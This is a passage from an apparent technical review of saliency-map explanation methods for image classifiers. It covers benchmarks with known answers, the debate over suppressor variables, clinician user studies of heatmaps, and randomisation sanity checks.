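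| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Two methods improved, and the best two hardly declined. But the targets for the complex questions were about twice as large, averaging 837 pixels against 428. A map that spread its scores evenly over every object in the scene would put roughly 0.16 of its total on the target for a simple question and 0.32 for a complex one. LRP and Integrated Gradients put at least 96 per cent of their scores on objects of some kind, so such a map is a fair baseline for them. If this uninformative map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, LRP falls from about 0.82 to 0.74, and Integrated Gradients from about 0.65 to 0.52. These are rough figures calculated from averages, but they suggest that the raw scores understate the decline.

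Arras and colleagues also left out questions that involve counting, about a third of the complex set, because the network answered them less reliably. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' test, the question specifies which objects to look for, and a map of the image doesn't have to score the question. In a conditional rule like "if there is a hitter, use the glove", one object in the image determines whether to use another, so the map has to account for the first object too.

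The choice of baseline and the size of the target mattered more than the complexity of the questions. On simple questions, Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but 0.27 with black. The plain gradient's score on simple questions rose from 0.49 to 0.82 for targets of more than 1,000 pixels.

The choice of answer key also affected the scores. Arras and colleagues found no single way to decide which objects are relevant to a complex question, so they made several keys. In one example, the narrowest key contains only a small brown sphere. A broader key adds the other small objects, which the question compares with the sphere, and the broadest adds every shiny object, because the search for the sphere includes them. Moving from the narrowest key to the broadest raised Integrated Gradients' score from 0.67 to 0.87, an increase five times as large as the 0.04 drop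 between simple and complex questions.

### Does the map change when the network's rule changes?

One way to test saliency maps without knowing the correct map in advance is to train networks that differ in whether a feature predicts the class, and check whether their maps differ. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks with a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dog images and 20 per cent of the cat images, a second with the watermark on half the images of each animal, and a third without it.

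The first group learned to use the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured how often a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. On images like those in its training data, the first group did so 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 79 per cent when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. The second group scored about 89 per cent in both cases.

They then applied five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, to every test image with and without the watermark. For each map they divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, whatever the network had learned. The watermark's presence explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training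 or appeared equally often on cats and dogs explained only 2 or 3 per cent. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

In a further test, they reversed the encoding of brightness, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures stayed the same and the networks learned them equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for two of the three groups of networks. As with the black ball, the score depends on the number that encodes the pixel, so a bright watermark gets a high score partly because its numbers are large. A plain edge detector, which doesn't depend on the encoding, also highlighted the watermark.

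Someone inspecting these maps could hardly have told the network with the shortcut from the others. It is harder to say whether the maps were unfaithful. The second group may have learned to subtract the watermark from the fur beneath it, and an unfamiliar watermark may have disturbed the third group, whose performance fell from 90 to 87 per cent when half the images had one. In both cases the watermark affected the output, so a faithful map might highlight it. The small share of variance also depends on how strong the shortcut is, and a watermark on 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats is only a moderate clue.

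Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, reports a small exercise with the opposite result. The book is a set of lecture notes with code, which Birchfield produced largely with an AI model. The exercise compares a network trained on ordinary photographs of cats and cars with one trained on the same photographs with a white square of 5 × 5 pixels added to the corner of every car photograph. The last two columns give the share of test images in which the highest point of the map fell inside the square's area.

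| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | with square | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square on cars | with square | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square on cars | without square | 63% | 56% | 92% |

Here the maps separated the two networks almost perfectly. The square was a much stronger clue than the watermark, since it appeared on every car and on no cat, so training did little to make the network learn anything else. The methods also differed, since Clark and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor the plain gradient, which is not multiplied by the pixel's value. The highest point of a map is also a different measure from the average score in an area, because a watermark can get twice the average importance in two networks but contain the highest point in only one.

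Since all of this changed at once, the two experiments can't show which difference mattered most. Birchfield also describes only one network of each kind, and none trained on images where the square appeared equally often on cats and cars. The exercise therefore shows that maps can reveal a perfect shortcut in a small network, but not that they can distinguish a useful clue from a familiar but useless one.

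### Information about the label, or use by the model

Clark and colleagues count a map as misleading if it highlights a watermark that contains no information about the animal. The same map would be correct under the definition of faithfulness used so far, as long as the network reacts to the watermark. Researchers disagree about which standard a correct map should meet.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue for the first. They want methods to have the *statistical association property*, which means that a feature may get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. They present this as a necessary but not sufficient condition. They argue that a map highlighting a feature unrelated to the label would mislead the doctors, scientists and loan applicants who use it.

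Under the other standard, a map is correct if it identifies the features the model uses. Kim and colleagues apply this standard when they derive the correct map from the network's rule, and Arras and colleagues apply it when they look for the region that triggered the answer. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most existing methods aim to identify these features. The two standards often agree, but they differ on a *suppressor variable*, which has no statistical link to the label but helps a model cancel noise in another feature.

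### A feature that only cancels noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The label *z* is either 1 or −1. The first feature measures the label plus some noise η, and the second measures only the noise:

$$x_1 = z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

The second feature alone is useless for predicting the label, but the model *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers the label exactly because subtracting *x*₂ cancels the noise.

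Suppose *z* = −1 and η = 3, so that *x*₁ = 2, *x*₂ = 3 and the output is −1. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the scores (2, −3). The suppressor, *x*₂, gets the score with the larger magnitude, and the model does depend on it. Setting *x*₂ to 0 would change the output to 2, and the model would choose the wrong class. The map is therefore correct if the question is which features the model uses, but wrong if the question is which features carry information about the label.

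Wilming and colleagues derived the scores of many methods for a more general version of this example. The gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP can all give the suppressor a non-zero score. An older method, Pattern, gives the suppressor zero because it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output equals *z*, which varies with *x*₁ but not with the noise, so Pattern's scores are (1, 0). *PatternLocal* extends the idea to non-linear models. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly when the data contained suppressors.

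Tests that delete features and measure the loss of accuracy don't settle the dispute. Deleting *x*₂ makes the model less accurate, so these tests give a better score to a map that highlights it. Wilming and colleagues see this as a flaw in the tests. Those who want maps to show what the model uses can reply that a map should highlight *x*₂ because the model uses it.

Even "use" has more than one meaning here. Suppose *x*₁ is the brightness of a pixel on an object, *x*₂ is the brightness of a pixel on the wall behind it, and both depend on the lamp in the room. If the lamp gets brighter, both features rise together and the output stays the same. If someone edits only the wall pixel in the image file, the output changes. The output depends on the wall pixel, and that dependence cancels the lamp's effect. Haufe and colleagues use such examples to question what it means for a model to base its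 decision on a feature.

The distinction can matter a lot in practice. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or to remove the influence of sex from another feature. A map that highlights sex is faithful in both cases, but an auditor would probably want to stop only the first use. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every input the model depends on, including suppressors.

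### The association standard and exclusive-or

The association standard also has a weakness with complex rules. If the label is the exclusive-or of two features, *a* and *b*, and each is present half the time, independently of the other, then knowing either feature alone leaves the label equally likely to be true or false. Neither feature on its own is associated with the label, so a method with the statistical association property would have to give both a score of 0, although together they determine the label.

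| Feature | Informative about the label alone | Informative once the other feature is known | Output changes if someone edits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ (label plus noise) | yes | yes | yes |
| *x*₂ (suppressor) | no | yes | yes |
| *a* or *b* in exclusive-or | no | yes | yes |

These three tests can't distinguish a suppressor from a feature in exclusive-or. A standard that considers features one at a time excludes both, and one that also counts joint information includes both. Haufe and colleagues describe a suppressor as statistically related to another feature that is informative by itself. Exclusive-or has no such feature, so this description could separate the two cases. But applying it requires knowing how the features in the data relate to each other, and a map computed from the model alone doesn't contain that information.

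The problem also affects *XAI-TRIS*. In its exclusive-or task, each pixel of the T is light as often as dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark, Wilming and Haufe nevertheless count the pixels of both shapes as important and describe this as equivalent to the definition by statistical dependence. That isn't true for single pixels, although their broader wording, which also admits features linked to the label "by construction", does cover the case. Wilming and colleagues are more cautious about their linear example, noting that they define importance for one feature at a time and that settings where features interact still need a clear definition.

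For complex reasoning, the more workable standard is whether a map shows what the model uses, because this doesn't rule out features that interact. But a map that meets this standard supports conclusions only about the model, so a doctor can't use it to conclude that a highlighted feature is a sign of disease.

### When the evidence is something missing

The absence of an object can be informative, and a model can use it, even though there is nothing to highlight. In the linear task of *XAI-TRIS*, an empty top left corner is as informative about the class as an L at the bottom right, so Clark and colleagues count both places as correct in every image. A standard based on what the model uses could also count both, since a network may check both places, or it could count only the shape that is present.

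Whether a saliency map can show that a missing feature matters depends largely on the method. Let *m* be 1 if a marker is present and 0 if it isn't, and let the model output *m* as its score for "car". In an image without the marker, Integrated Gradients gives *m* a score of 0 if the baseline has no marker either, because *m* is the same in both. If the baseline includes the marker, the score is −1, which correctly shows that the absence lowered the output. The gradient is 1 whether or not the marker is there, so a gradient map can highlight the empty spot where the marker would be.

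In both experiments with artificial marks, the absence of the mark could itself be evidence. In the watermark study, the mark always appeared in the same place, so for the first group of networks its absence was a clue that the animal was a cat. Yet in images without the watermark, that area received only about average importance. In Birchfield's exercise, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the empty corner in 92 per cent of images without the square. Birchfield treats this as a sign that the network is fixed on that spot regardless of what is there. But the map may also be correct, since a network that has learned "square means car" should take an empty corner as evidence for a cat.

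This works only if the missing object has a fixed place, which the boxes in Kim and colleagues' images do not. Arras and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out existence questions whose answer was "no", because no object in the scene matched them.

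## Whether saliency maps help the people who use them

A saliency map can match an experimenter's answer key perfectly and still make no difference to the decisions of the person using it. A radiologist may already have noticed everything the heatmap highlights, or may not know what to conclude from it. To find out whether maps help, researchers have to compare people's decisions with and without them.

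### What counts as help

*Practical utility* is the improvement in a user's decisions that comes from adding a map to the information the user already has or could get more cheaply. Let *Q* be the quality of the decisions, such as the share that are correct, and let *s* be the other information:

$$U = Q(s + \text{map}) - Q(s)$$

*s* always includes the input and the model's prediction. It should also include any signal that is relevant to the decision and easier to obtain than the map, such as the model's confidence or its output for an edited copy of the input. If the map misleads people, its utility is negative.

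Suppose features *a* and *b* are both present, the model outputs 1, and a user has to say whether removing *a* alone would change the output. If the model is equally likely to use only *a* or only *b*, a user without a map is right half the time. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) if the model uses *a* and (0, 1) if it uses *b*, so a user with the map is always right, and the map's utility is 50 percentage points. If the model instead follows either AND or OR, the map is (½, ½) in both cases, so the user still has to guess and the utility is 0. A user who can remove *a* and rerun the model will get the right answer under all four rules, so the map adds nothing for that user.

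Trust and satisfaction are different quantities, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models for medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six tested directly whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions, and two of these found an improvement. More trust improves decisions only if people place it in correct predictions. People's opinions of their own understanding are also unreliable. In one reviewed study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

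Even a faithful saliency map may be too intricate to read or contain nothing the user needs. An unfaithful map can help by accident, for example if it marks a tumour that the radiologist had overlooked, even though the network relied on something else.

### An argument from complexity

The experiments with known answers suggest an argument against relying on a map to find out how a model reasons:

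1. People who consult a map usually don't know how complex the model's reasoning is.
2. Maps become less accurate as the reasoning becomes more complex.
3. The map doesn't show whether the reasoning is simple or complex.
4. A map alone therefore can't reveal the reasoning, because its user can't tell whether it is accurate.

Some users know how complex a model's reasoning is, but they learn this from sources other than the saliency map. A developer may have chosen a design like BagNet, in which distant regions of the image can't interact, and anyone who can run the model can test it for interactions. Models also tend to learn simple patterns, a tendency called simplicity bias, so users who know that the training data contained an easy shortcut have reason to expect the model to use it. A clinician who sees a heatmap beside a finished prediction will rarely have any of this information.

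How much accuracy falls with complexity depends on the method and the task. Every method Kim and colleagues tested in SMERF did worse on complex rules, but Arras and colleagues measured only a small decline for LRP and Integrated Gradients on questions about several objects. A less accurate map may also still be useful. If a watermark gets 60 per cent of a map's score and irrelevant objects get the rest, the user may still notice the watermark. The second premise is best read as a tendency with exceptions. The argument still holds if the user can't recognise the exceptions.

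The third premise is well supported for a single map from a complete and linear method, since some additive model always has the same map. But users can detect an interaction by comparing several maps. With both features absent in the baseline, *a* scores 0 under the AND rule when only *a* is present and ½ when *b* is present too. In an additive model, *a*'s score couldn't depend on *b*. However, computing the Shapley values for AND already involves running the model on all four combinations of *a* and *b*, and the four outputs (0, 0, 0 and 1) are enough to identify the rule directly. Comparing maps is also harder with photographs, because the same feature seldom appears twice in otherwise identical surroundings unless someone edits the image.

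A more practical objection is that few users need to know the whole rule. Someone who suspects that a hospital's tag influences a diagnosis needs a map only to check that one hypothesis. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recommends that such a user compute maps for images that contain the suspected signal, and for the class associated with it. The argument from complexity doesn't rule out this use. But the user can often test such a specific hypothesis directly, by adding or removing the tag and running the model again. A direct test also avoids the problem in the watermark study, where maps highlighted the watermark whether or not it had predicted the class in training.

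### Finding a fault nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues based their advice on experiments with faults they had introduced deliberately. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85 per cent of the predictions switched to the class that went with the signal. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10 per cent for every signal and class.

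They then took images that contained the tag and compared the networks' maps with a correct map for the faulty network, in which only the tag was highlighted. The table gives the visual similarity between the two, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
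| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it. But on the dog photographs, they highlighted it almost as clearly when the network ignored it, and the gradient highlighted it slightly more clearly. A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound network.

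Blur led to the opposite error. With every method, it was hard to see that a network relied on the blurred background. Blur is a quality of a large area, not a distinct object like a tag, so even if a map highlighted the whole background, the user couldn't tell from it that the background's sharpness mattered.

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at an image that contains one, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on clean images, reasoning that similar maps would give no warning. They concluded that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. But for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, similarity ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. This difference may not warn a user, though, because two sound networks can also have different maps, and a user with only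 one network has nothing to compare it with.

The same researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups knew about possible spurious signals. Without any explanation, the median rating of a faulty network was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 3 in both, although the effect was statistically significant only for the uninformed group. Only informed participants who used TCAV, a method that tests a model for concepts the user names in advance, rejected the faulty network, with a median rating of 2.

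These maps were somewhat useful in practice, since they lowered the faulty network's rating to 3, while the uninformed group's median rating for a normal network stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company whose reviewers are undecided might well release the model.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity measures. In their simulated test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct map, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. Because these scores are so close, the measure is of little use for judging whether a map is useful.

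Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, and guessing would give 0.5.

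Integrated Gradients maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on a dataset of simple flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on one of three-dimensional shapes. The classifier beat chance even on images that lacked the signal and came from classes that had never carried it in training. Its accuracy on these images was at least 0.98 for the three-dimensional shapes, although Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign in the maps that a person could have used.

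Saliency maps can therefore contain information about a fault that people miss. Extracting that information required explanations from 140 networks already known to be faulty or sound, all involving the same signal. A user looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have such a collection, and anyone who could build one would already know which signal to test for. To be useful in practice, the classifier would also have to outperform one that uses only the networks' outputs.

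### Predicting what a model will do

People may also study maps to learn how a model behaves and predict its answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map for each image. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. Each participant did this three times with a single type of map. Hiding the maps during the test prevented people from simply reading the answers off them.

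Colin and colleagues define utility as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}$$

A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. As a control, one group saw maps of where people tend to look, computed without the model. If any colourful overlay made people pay closer attention, these maps would help too.

The experiment used three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In the second, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which people can't tell apart by overall shape. In the third, it often confused two species of fox. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the predictions that participants saw were wrong, so recognising the animal wasn't enough to predict the model's answer.

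| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, computed without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one area at a time) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM raised average accuracy on the huskies and wolves from about 62 to 82 per cent, the largest benefit in the experiment. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly on this task, and the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on the leaves. On the foxes, no method did better than showing no map.

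Faithfulness scores didn't predict which maps would help users. Colin and colleagues scored faithfulness by deleting the pixels a map ranked highest and measuring how far the class score fell. On the two tasks where maps were useful, some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. This is a good reason not to choose a method for human users by its deletion score. Faithfulness may still be important, because deletion is only one way to measure it and can be misleading when features interact.

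Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears of both species, a participant still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. They measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task. The more alike these regions were, the less the maps helped, and they were most alike for the foxes. The comparison covers only three tasks, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

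In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes that saliency maps are enough to identify biases in simpler contexts but are ineffective in complex scenarios. This fits the argument from complexity, since a network that relies on snow is following a fairly simple rule. But a difficult scenario doesn't have to involve complex reasoning. The fox network might have used a single region, such as the ears, and a map could have located that region correctly without helping anyone predict the answer.

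The experiment also compared giving people maps with giving them no explanation, which is a weak baseline. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues in which saliency maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. Someone who already has those images may gain little from a map.

### Judging a single prediction

A doctor looking at an X-ray needs to know whether to believe the model's prediction for it. The model's confidence already gives some indication, so a heatmap is worth adding only if it improves on that confidence. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer. They trained both on X-rays from a hospital in the United States and evaluated them on other X-rays from the same hospital,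 from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the decisions that a finding was present were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

The maps often pointed to a different place from the one radiologists chose. For 520 findings at Stanford, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area 57.5 per cent of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1 per cent for the Vision Transformer. The point that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the area 88.8 per cent of the time. Some of the maps that missed may accurately show that the network used the wrong evidence, and these maps could still be useful if they exposed the network's errors.

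To test this, Chapagai and colleagues summarised each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's score inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

A map that spreads its score evenly over the image has an *E* of 1. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct positive had a higher *E* than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. They did the same for the network's confidence, measured by how far its output lay from the decision threshold. The last column shows the effect of adding *E* to an error detector that used this confidence and the agreement between the network's outputs for an image and its mirror image.

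| Site (convolutional network) | Map alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

After allowing for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

In Hanoi, the map contained some information but still made the detector worse. The researchers had calibrated the detector at the training hospital, where, among equally confident predictions, those whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right, so the detector treated a sign of a correct prediction as a sign of an error. Much of this reversal probably reflects the different mix of findings at the two sites. When the researchers recalibrated the detector with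 local labels, the map still didn't help with false positives. For missed findings, local recalibration produced gains of up to 0.052, but this analysis was exploratory and needed labelled X-rays from Hanoi.

For the convolutional network, there is also a mathematical reason to expect little from Grad-CAM. The network averages its last grids and takes a weighted sum, so the values of the map *M*, before the negative ones are set to zero, add up to

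$$\sum_{\text{cells}} M = Z\,(f-b)$$

where *Z* is the number of cells, *f* is the class score and *b* is a constant. The total amount of evidence is therefore already in the score, and the map adds only its location. Location would help if false positives came from evidence in implausible places, but most came from evidence inside the chest, just like correct ones.

If a hospital in Hanoi had kept only the half of the convolutional network's positive findings that the network was most confident about, the share that were wrong would have fallen from 57 to 42 per cent. Keeping the half whose saliency maps concentrated most on the chest would have lowered it only to 50 per cent.

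However, *E* is a crude summary. A map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the correct lung, though an experienced reader might notice the mistake. The study shows the limits of one automatic check, but no radiologists used the maps to make decisions, so we can't tell from it how much people would gain from looking at them.

### What clinicians do with a heatmap

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 clinicians to see an AI model's predictions with or without image-based explanations (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*). The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each was to see two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically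 biased model. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). This result is consistent with explanations doing slight harm or undoing more than half the damage, but it doesn't support relying on them as a safeguard.

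The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see what the model was using and still didn't correct for it, so the complexity of the model's reasoning was not why the explanations failed. Even an accurate map of a simple rule is of no practical use if its readers don't draw the right conclusion.

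A mammography experiment by Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) supports the same conclusion. Ud Din and colleagues report that 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and that neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with additional numerical information made them less likely to follow incorrect AI suggestions. Mehrizi and colleagues designed these explanations by hand, so errors in a saliency method can't explain the result.

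When AI helps, most of the benefit seems to come from its predictions. In a study by Jin and colleagues (2024), which Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with its predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and 31 per cent of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the maps became worse. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) found that 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the AI's explanations grew more elaborate.

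The review's overall count looks more favourable, with a positive effect in 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions directly. But Ud Din and colleagues include the neurosurgeon study in the 23, citing the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, and nearly all of that rise came from the AI's predictions. A comparison with no AI can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Many of the studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians.

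Two studies of melanoma diagnosis did make the right comparison, between AI with explanations and AI alone, and reached different results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases, from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent. Adding explanations did not raise it significantly further. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 per cent with AI alone to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

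The second result is the best evidence here that adding explanations can help more than the prediction alone. But both systems, as their titles indicate, imitate how a dermatologist explains a diagnosis, so a plain heatmap might not do as well. The same dermatologists also worked with and without explanations, so practice could have contributed to the improvement if the explanations came second.

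Weaker evidence hints that maps might help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports a study of clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians' confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. Both differences are in the desired direction, but the standard errors were large, and a change in confidence doesn't always lead to a better diagnosis.

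### Simulated users and the missing comparison

Most of these studies didn't vary how complex the model's reasoning was. They measured whether maps helped with particular models and tasks, so they can't separate the effect of complexity from the effects of unfamiliar images, poor displays or readers who trust the AI too much. A direct test would use the same images with some models that follow simple rules and others that follow complex ones, give people the maps from each, and compare how much the maps improve their answers.

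Such a test would need many participants, but software can do some of the preliminary work. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the participants of a user study with a machine-learning model, called an agent. The researcher chooses the question that users will have to answer and collects many examples with the correct answers. The agent then trains on exactly the information that a person would see, such as the input and its saliency map. Its accuracy on new examples measures how much that information helps with the question. Training a second agent without the map, or with a signal that takes less computation, provides the comparison needed to judge the map's practical utility.

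Chen and colleagues applied the idea to three questions: what a model will predict, whether its output will rise if a given feature increases, and whether its training data contained a systematic error. When their agents did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people showed a similar gap. On the second question, an agent can sometimes do better than the limit in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because it also sees the input and the prediction and trains on a particular family of models.

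The same procedure could measure the effect of complexity. A researcher could train networks on rules like those in SMERF, give an agent the networks' saliency maps, and ask it what would happen if one object disappeared. If the agent can't find the answer after extensive training, people probably can't either. An agent's success would be weaker evidence that people could succeed. The classifiers of Cardozo and colleagues succeeded with maps in which people could see nothing wrong, and an agent doesn't share the habits that led clinicians to follow a biased model.

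## What robustness to complex reasoning would require

An experiment with simulated users could measure how much less helpful a method's explanations become as a model's rule gets more complex. Researchers would also need a standard for judging the result. *Robustness to reasoning complexity* is the degree to which an explanation method stays accurate, or signals that it is not, as the model's reasoning grows more complex. Researchers in this field usually use "robust" in other senses, and a method can be robust in those senses while misreporting conditional rules.

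### Three other properties

| Property | What the tester changes | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | the input, slightly | the map hardly changes |
| Sensitivity to weights | the network's weights | the map changes |
| Adversarial resistance | the input, in a way chosen to cause an error | the model's answer stays the same |
| Robustness to reasoning complexity | the rule the model follows | the explanation stays accurate or comes with a warning |

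*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes stability tests as measuring how much a map changes between similar inputs. Stability makes sense when the model treats both inputs alike, but a model that follows a conditional rule often treats similar inputs differently. Suppose the rule is "if *b*, use *a*; otherwise use *t*", and *b* counts as present above 0.5. If *b* falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the model switches from *a* to *t*, so an accurate explanation has to change too. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable, but it would be useless because it couldn't show this switch.

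Adversarial resistance is a property of the model, not the explanation. It can make some maps cleaner, but Kim and colleagues found that maps were worse for complex rules even in networks trained to resist attacks.

### Randomising the network

Sensitivity to weights has received the most attention, because a method that gives the same map for different networks can't explain any of them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them. For example, if a CT scan gets the same map from a network trained on the real diagnoses and one trained on randomly assigned diagnoses,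 the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the layer randomization test. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector.

The results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. A bird in the photograph was still visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, so the outline of the picture can show through even when the gradient is random. But the signs of the scores no longer matched, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

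Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to it. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike. The task is a confounder because it affects both the network and the test images.

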